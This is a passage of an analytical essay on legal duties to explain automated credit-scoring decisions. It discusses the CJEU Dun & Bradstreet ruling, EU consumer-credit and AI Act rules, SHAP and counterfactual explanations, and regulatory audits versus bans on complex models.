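- the formula that produced the score;
- the value she got for each factor;
- the ranges within which different data get the same value.

The expert also wanted the company to list scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check whether its account was accurate.

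The Court of Justice required less than this. According to the passage quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*, the company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data in a form she can understand. The Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* summarises this as a duty to provide an explanation rather than the algorithm itself. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

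A company can't refuse to explain a credit score simply by citing trade secrets. It has to show the disputed information to an authority or a court, which then weighs the competing interests, according to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025).

The words "actually applied" mean that the European duty requires a faithful explanation, not just one that sounds reasonable. The ruling therefore gives little support to Rudin's fear that the GDPR accepts unfaithful explanations. But the Court didn't require agencies to use interpretable models, and running an opaque model can show whether a counterfactual about it is true, so agencies remain free to explain opaque models instead of replacing them.

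After winning in Austria, CK waited more than five years for a ruling on what the company had to tell her about a €10 contract. Few people would pursue a case for that long, so companies may keep giving poor explanations because nobody challenges them, whatever standard the Court has set.

### The new European rules

EU countries have had to apply a new Consumer Credit Directive since 20 November 2026. If a lender uses automated processing of personal data to assess someone's credit, Article 18(8) lets that person ask for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision. They can also give their own view and ask for a human review.

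Article 86 of the EU's AI Act entitles people to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the role a high-risk system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. High-risk systems include those used for credit scoring. The act as passed generally applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules on high-risk systems.

The date may matter little for most consumer loans. Article 86 applies only where no other EU law provides the same right, and Górski (2026) argues in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* that the Consumer Credit Directive therefore displaces it for credit scoring. The directive also has a lower threshold than the GDPR. Automated processing only has to be involved in the assessment, so a lender can't avoid the duty by having an employee sign off on each score.

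| Law | Does it require fidelity? | Can an opaque model with an explanation comply? |
|---|---|---|
| ECOA | Yes, about which factors counted | Yes, if the reasons are accurate |
| GDPR | Yes, about the procedure and principles applied | Yes |
| Consumer Credit Directive | The text asks for clarity, and courts may borrow the GDPR standard | Probably |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The text asks for clear and meaningful explanations, and fidelity is a matter of interpretation | Probably |

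Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, give the fullest argument that post-hoc explanations can satisfy Article 86. They read Article 86 as requiring a short, stable explanation that names all the features that mattered and no others. They rated ten methods from 1 to 5 on properties like these, rescaled the ratings to a maximum of 1, and averaged them in three groups. The table gives their results for SHAP and anchors, along with results for LIME calculated from their ratings using the same formula.

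| Method | Faithfulness | Robustness | Brevity | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Anchors | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| LIME | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

Sovrano and colleagues warn that these scores do not prove compliance. The scores are also not measurements, since ChatGPT drafted them and the researchers revised them all after reading the literature. SHAP gets the maximum score for faithfulness, although Bilodeau and colleagues proved that it can be no better than guessing at how a small change in a feature would affect the model's output.

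Averaging the scores is also a problem because it lets brevity make up for poor robustness. Anchors rank second this way, but a court would be unlikely to accept an unreliable reason just because it was short. A supplier could still advertise a score of 0.80, and a hurried buyer might mistake it for a legal opinion.

### Explanation as "regulatory fiction"

Górski thinks that technical explanations often amount to a "regulatory fiction", in which a lender complies with transparency rules but the customer learns nothing useful. A refused applicant might read that her age contributed 40% to the decision. She can't tell what that percentage means, whether it was fair or what to do next. Before the Court of Justice ruled on CK's case, courts in Amsterdam and Austria had accepted information about a model's general weights. Such information can mislead an applicant even when it is correct, because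 income may carry half the weight in the model overall while her own refusal was due to her credit history.

Górski's remedy is what he calls justifiable AI. Judges justify a decision by setting out the facts, the rules and an argument that connects them, not by reporting what went on in their brains. Other people can then check whether the argument holds. Górski wants lenders to do the same by explaining which data they used, why those data are relevant and how the score fitted into the decision.

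This would make letters easier to understand and dispute, but it could also make them less faithful to the model. A lender could write a persuasive argument for refusing someone with heavy debts when the model's output had actually depended on her profession. She would then pay off her debts without improving her chances. The manager who blames a lack of money, in the example from Hatherley and colleagues, presents the same problem. A justification is useful to a refused applicant only if it cites the facts that decided her case, so lenders would still need a reliable method for finding out what the model used.

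Górski's criticism applies to interpretable models too. An expert can understand a logistic regression, but most customers would understand a list of its coefficients no better than a list of SHAP values. Replacing the opaque model would make it easier to write a truthful letter, but the letter could still be unclear.

### Finding a mistake in the file

The best argument for giving reasons, even crude ones, is that credit files contain mistakes. When Congress added the duty to ECOA in 1976, a Senate report said it would let people correct the mistake when a lender had acted on wrong or inadequate information. It also said lenders would discriminate less if they knew they would have to explain their decisions.

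Suppose the invented applicant with 48 points repaid a large loan last year, but her file still lists it. Without the mistake she would get 20 points for debt instead of 8, and would pass with exactly 60. A letter that gives "debt" as a reason prompts her to check the debts listed on her credit report. The attribution could be far off about how many points she lost and still help her find the mistake.

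A counterfactual explanation might not alert her to the false debt. The lender could truthfully tell her that it would have approved her with a higher income, and she would have no reason to suspect the debt. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, argue that this is a general weakness. They distinguish recourse, which helps someone get a better decision next time, from contestability, which means having enough information to demand that the lender revoke its existing decision. Counterfactuals are the usual choice for recourse, but they are an inefficient way to find errors in the data or the calculation. The program that generates them treats the recorded data as correct, so it cannot detect a false entry.

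Huang and Grote suggest letting people run a limited number of their own queries on the model. If the applicant entered her true debt and the model approved her, she could show that the mistake had decided her case, something Glenn Rodríguez could not show the parole board about his own. Limiting the number of queries would make it harder for rivals to copy the model.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend much the same approach on mathematical grounds. This approach would work equally well for an opaque model and a scorecard. The applicant would still need to see her data first, because she can't correct an entry she doesn't know about.

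American law already provides part of this. A separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires a lender to say when it relied on information from outside sources such as a credit report. The applicant can then get the report and dispute its contents. According to the CFPB commentary, the lender must still give the specific reasons. The two duties work best together, because she can use the reasons to see which part of the report to read closely.

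An error in the model itself is much harder for an applicant to find. If a lender's model wrongly treats everyone in some profession as a bad risk, the reason given to each refused applicant may be true and the data behind it correct. Somebody would have to compare many applicants to see that people in that profession repay their loans as reliably as others.

### Banning complex models or auditing them

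*Unpacking the Black Box* (2021), by Laura Blattner, Scott Nelson and Jann Spiess, studies what a regulator should do about such faults. Their mathematical model includes the conflict of interest between lender and regulator described earlier. In their model, the regulator can take in only limited information about the algorithm. It can restrict lenders to algorithms simple enough to inspect completely, or it can allow complex ones and choose what to examine.

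They proved that restricting lenders to simple models is wasteful if complex models predict sufficiently better and the conflict of interest between lenders and the public is limited. But the benefit of allowing complex models depends on what the regulator examines. A general explanation, such as a list of the features with the most influence on average, is usually a poor choice because it can describe most decisions well but miss the ones where the lender's interests and the public's diverge. The regulator does better by measuring the particular harm it is worried about, such as a racial gap in refusals.

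An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a regulator worries that lenders refuse too many reliable borrowers in a poor district, and considers each such refusal as bad as a default.

| Rule | Defaults avoided, compared with a simple model | Extra reliable borrowers refused | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple models only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Complex models, with a general explanation | 120 | 150 | -30 |
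| Complex models, with an audit of refusals in the district | 100 | 20 | 80 |

The lender gives up some accuracy to pass the audit, but both sides do better than under the ban. If the complex model avoided only 15 defaults after the audit, the net result would be -5, and the ban would be better.

Blattner, Nelson and Spiess then tested the idea on consumer lending data. When the regulator oversaw complex models with explanation tools aimed at a specific harm, those models did better than simple, transparent ones by both the lender's and the regulator's standards.

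This conflicts with Rudin's position less than it seems to, because her ban would apply only where an interpretable model performs equally well, and their argument gives no reason to allow a complex model in that case. On data like FICO's, where the best additive model matched the neural networks, both approaches favour the interpretable model. They disagree on data like Alcarva's if the neural network still performs better after a serious attempt to build a better interpretable model. Even then, they agree that a general post-hoc explanation is a bad basis for approval.

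To audit for a specific harm, a regulator must know which harm to look for and be able to measure it. American lenders generally may not ask about race except on mortgage applications, so an auditor usually has to estimate applicants' race.

The law has also moved away from such audits. According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* page, in April 2026 the bureau removed the "effects test" from the regulation and stated that ECOA does not recognise disparate-impact liability. Under that test, a lender could be liable for a policy that disproportionately harmed one group, even if the lender did not intend to discriminate. The change took effect on 21 July 2026, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*.

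Federal law therefore still requires lenders to give a reason for each refusal, but it gives regulators less ground to act on a pattern of refusals. The pattern is more important to check, according to Blattner, Nelson and Spiess's analysis.

Some states still judge lending by its effects. Steptoe's *CFPB finalizes rule narrowing fair lending regulations* describes new rules on disparate impact in New Jersey and a settlement in which Massachusetts accused a student lender of using AI models that could harm Black, Hispanic and non-citizen applicants. Giving good reasons in each letter would not have answered that accusation, because it was about the models' effects.

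### Whether the duty changed lenders' models

If the duty to give reasons works against entrenchment, we would expect some lenders to have avoided or dropped opaque models because of it. Górski cites research on banks and their supervisors which found that banks tend to choose simpler models that are accurate enough, and he says this matches his own experience. He also reports that legal requirements are one of the main reasons organisations adopt internal rules on explanation. This is some evidence that the law discourages opaque models.

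But the same research found that banks valued interpretability mainly for improving their models and supporting their developers, rather than for informing customers. Those banks might have chosen simple models without any legal duty. FICO might have too, since it had used scorecards for decades and interpretability was only one of its stated reasons for preferring logistic regression. By contrast, SHAP's popularity in the Bank of England's survey suggests that many financial firms consider it good enough for some purpose, though the survey doesn't show how many used it when writing to customers they had refused.

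SCHUFA's later conduct is more suggestive. In 2025, after both European judgments, it announced a new score, based on twelve criteria, that consumers would be able to recalculate themselves. Its old weights were still secret when it went to court, but it now promised to publish the points behind the new score. The judgments probably contributed, although SCHUFA had also faced years of public criticism, and the main complaint about its old score had been secrecy rather than complexity.

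The withdrawal of the American circulars offers a way to test whether the fear of having to validate explanations had kept some lenders from using opaque models. If it had, those models should have spread faster in consumer lending after May 2025. Researchers could compare consumer loans with loans to larger businesses, where the rules on giving reasons were already looser. Other things changed over the same period, including the models themselves. The comparison would therefore also need lenders' internal records showing which models they considered and why they rejected them, which bank examiners can request but refused applicants can't.
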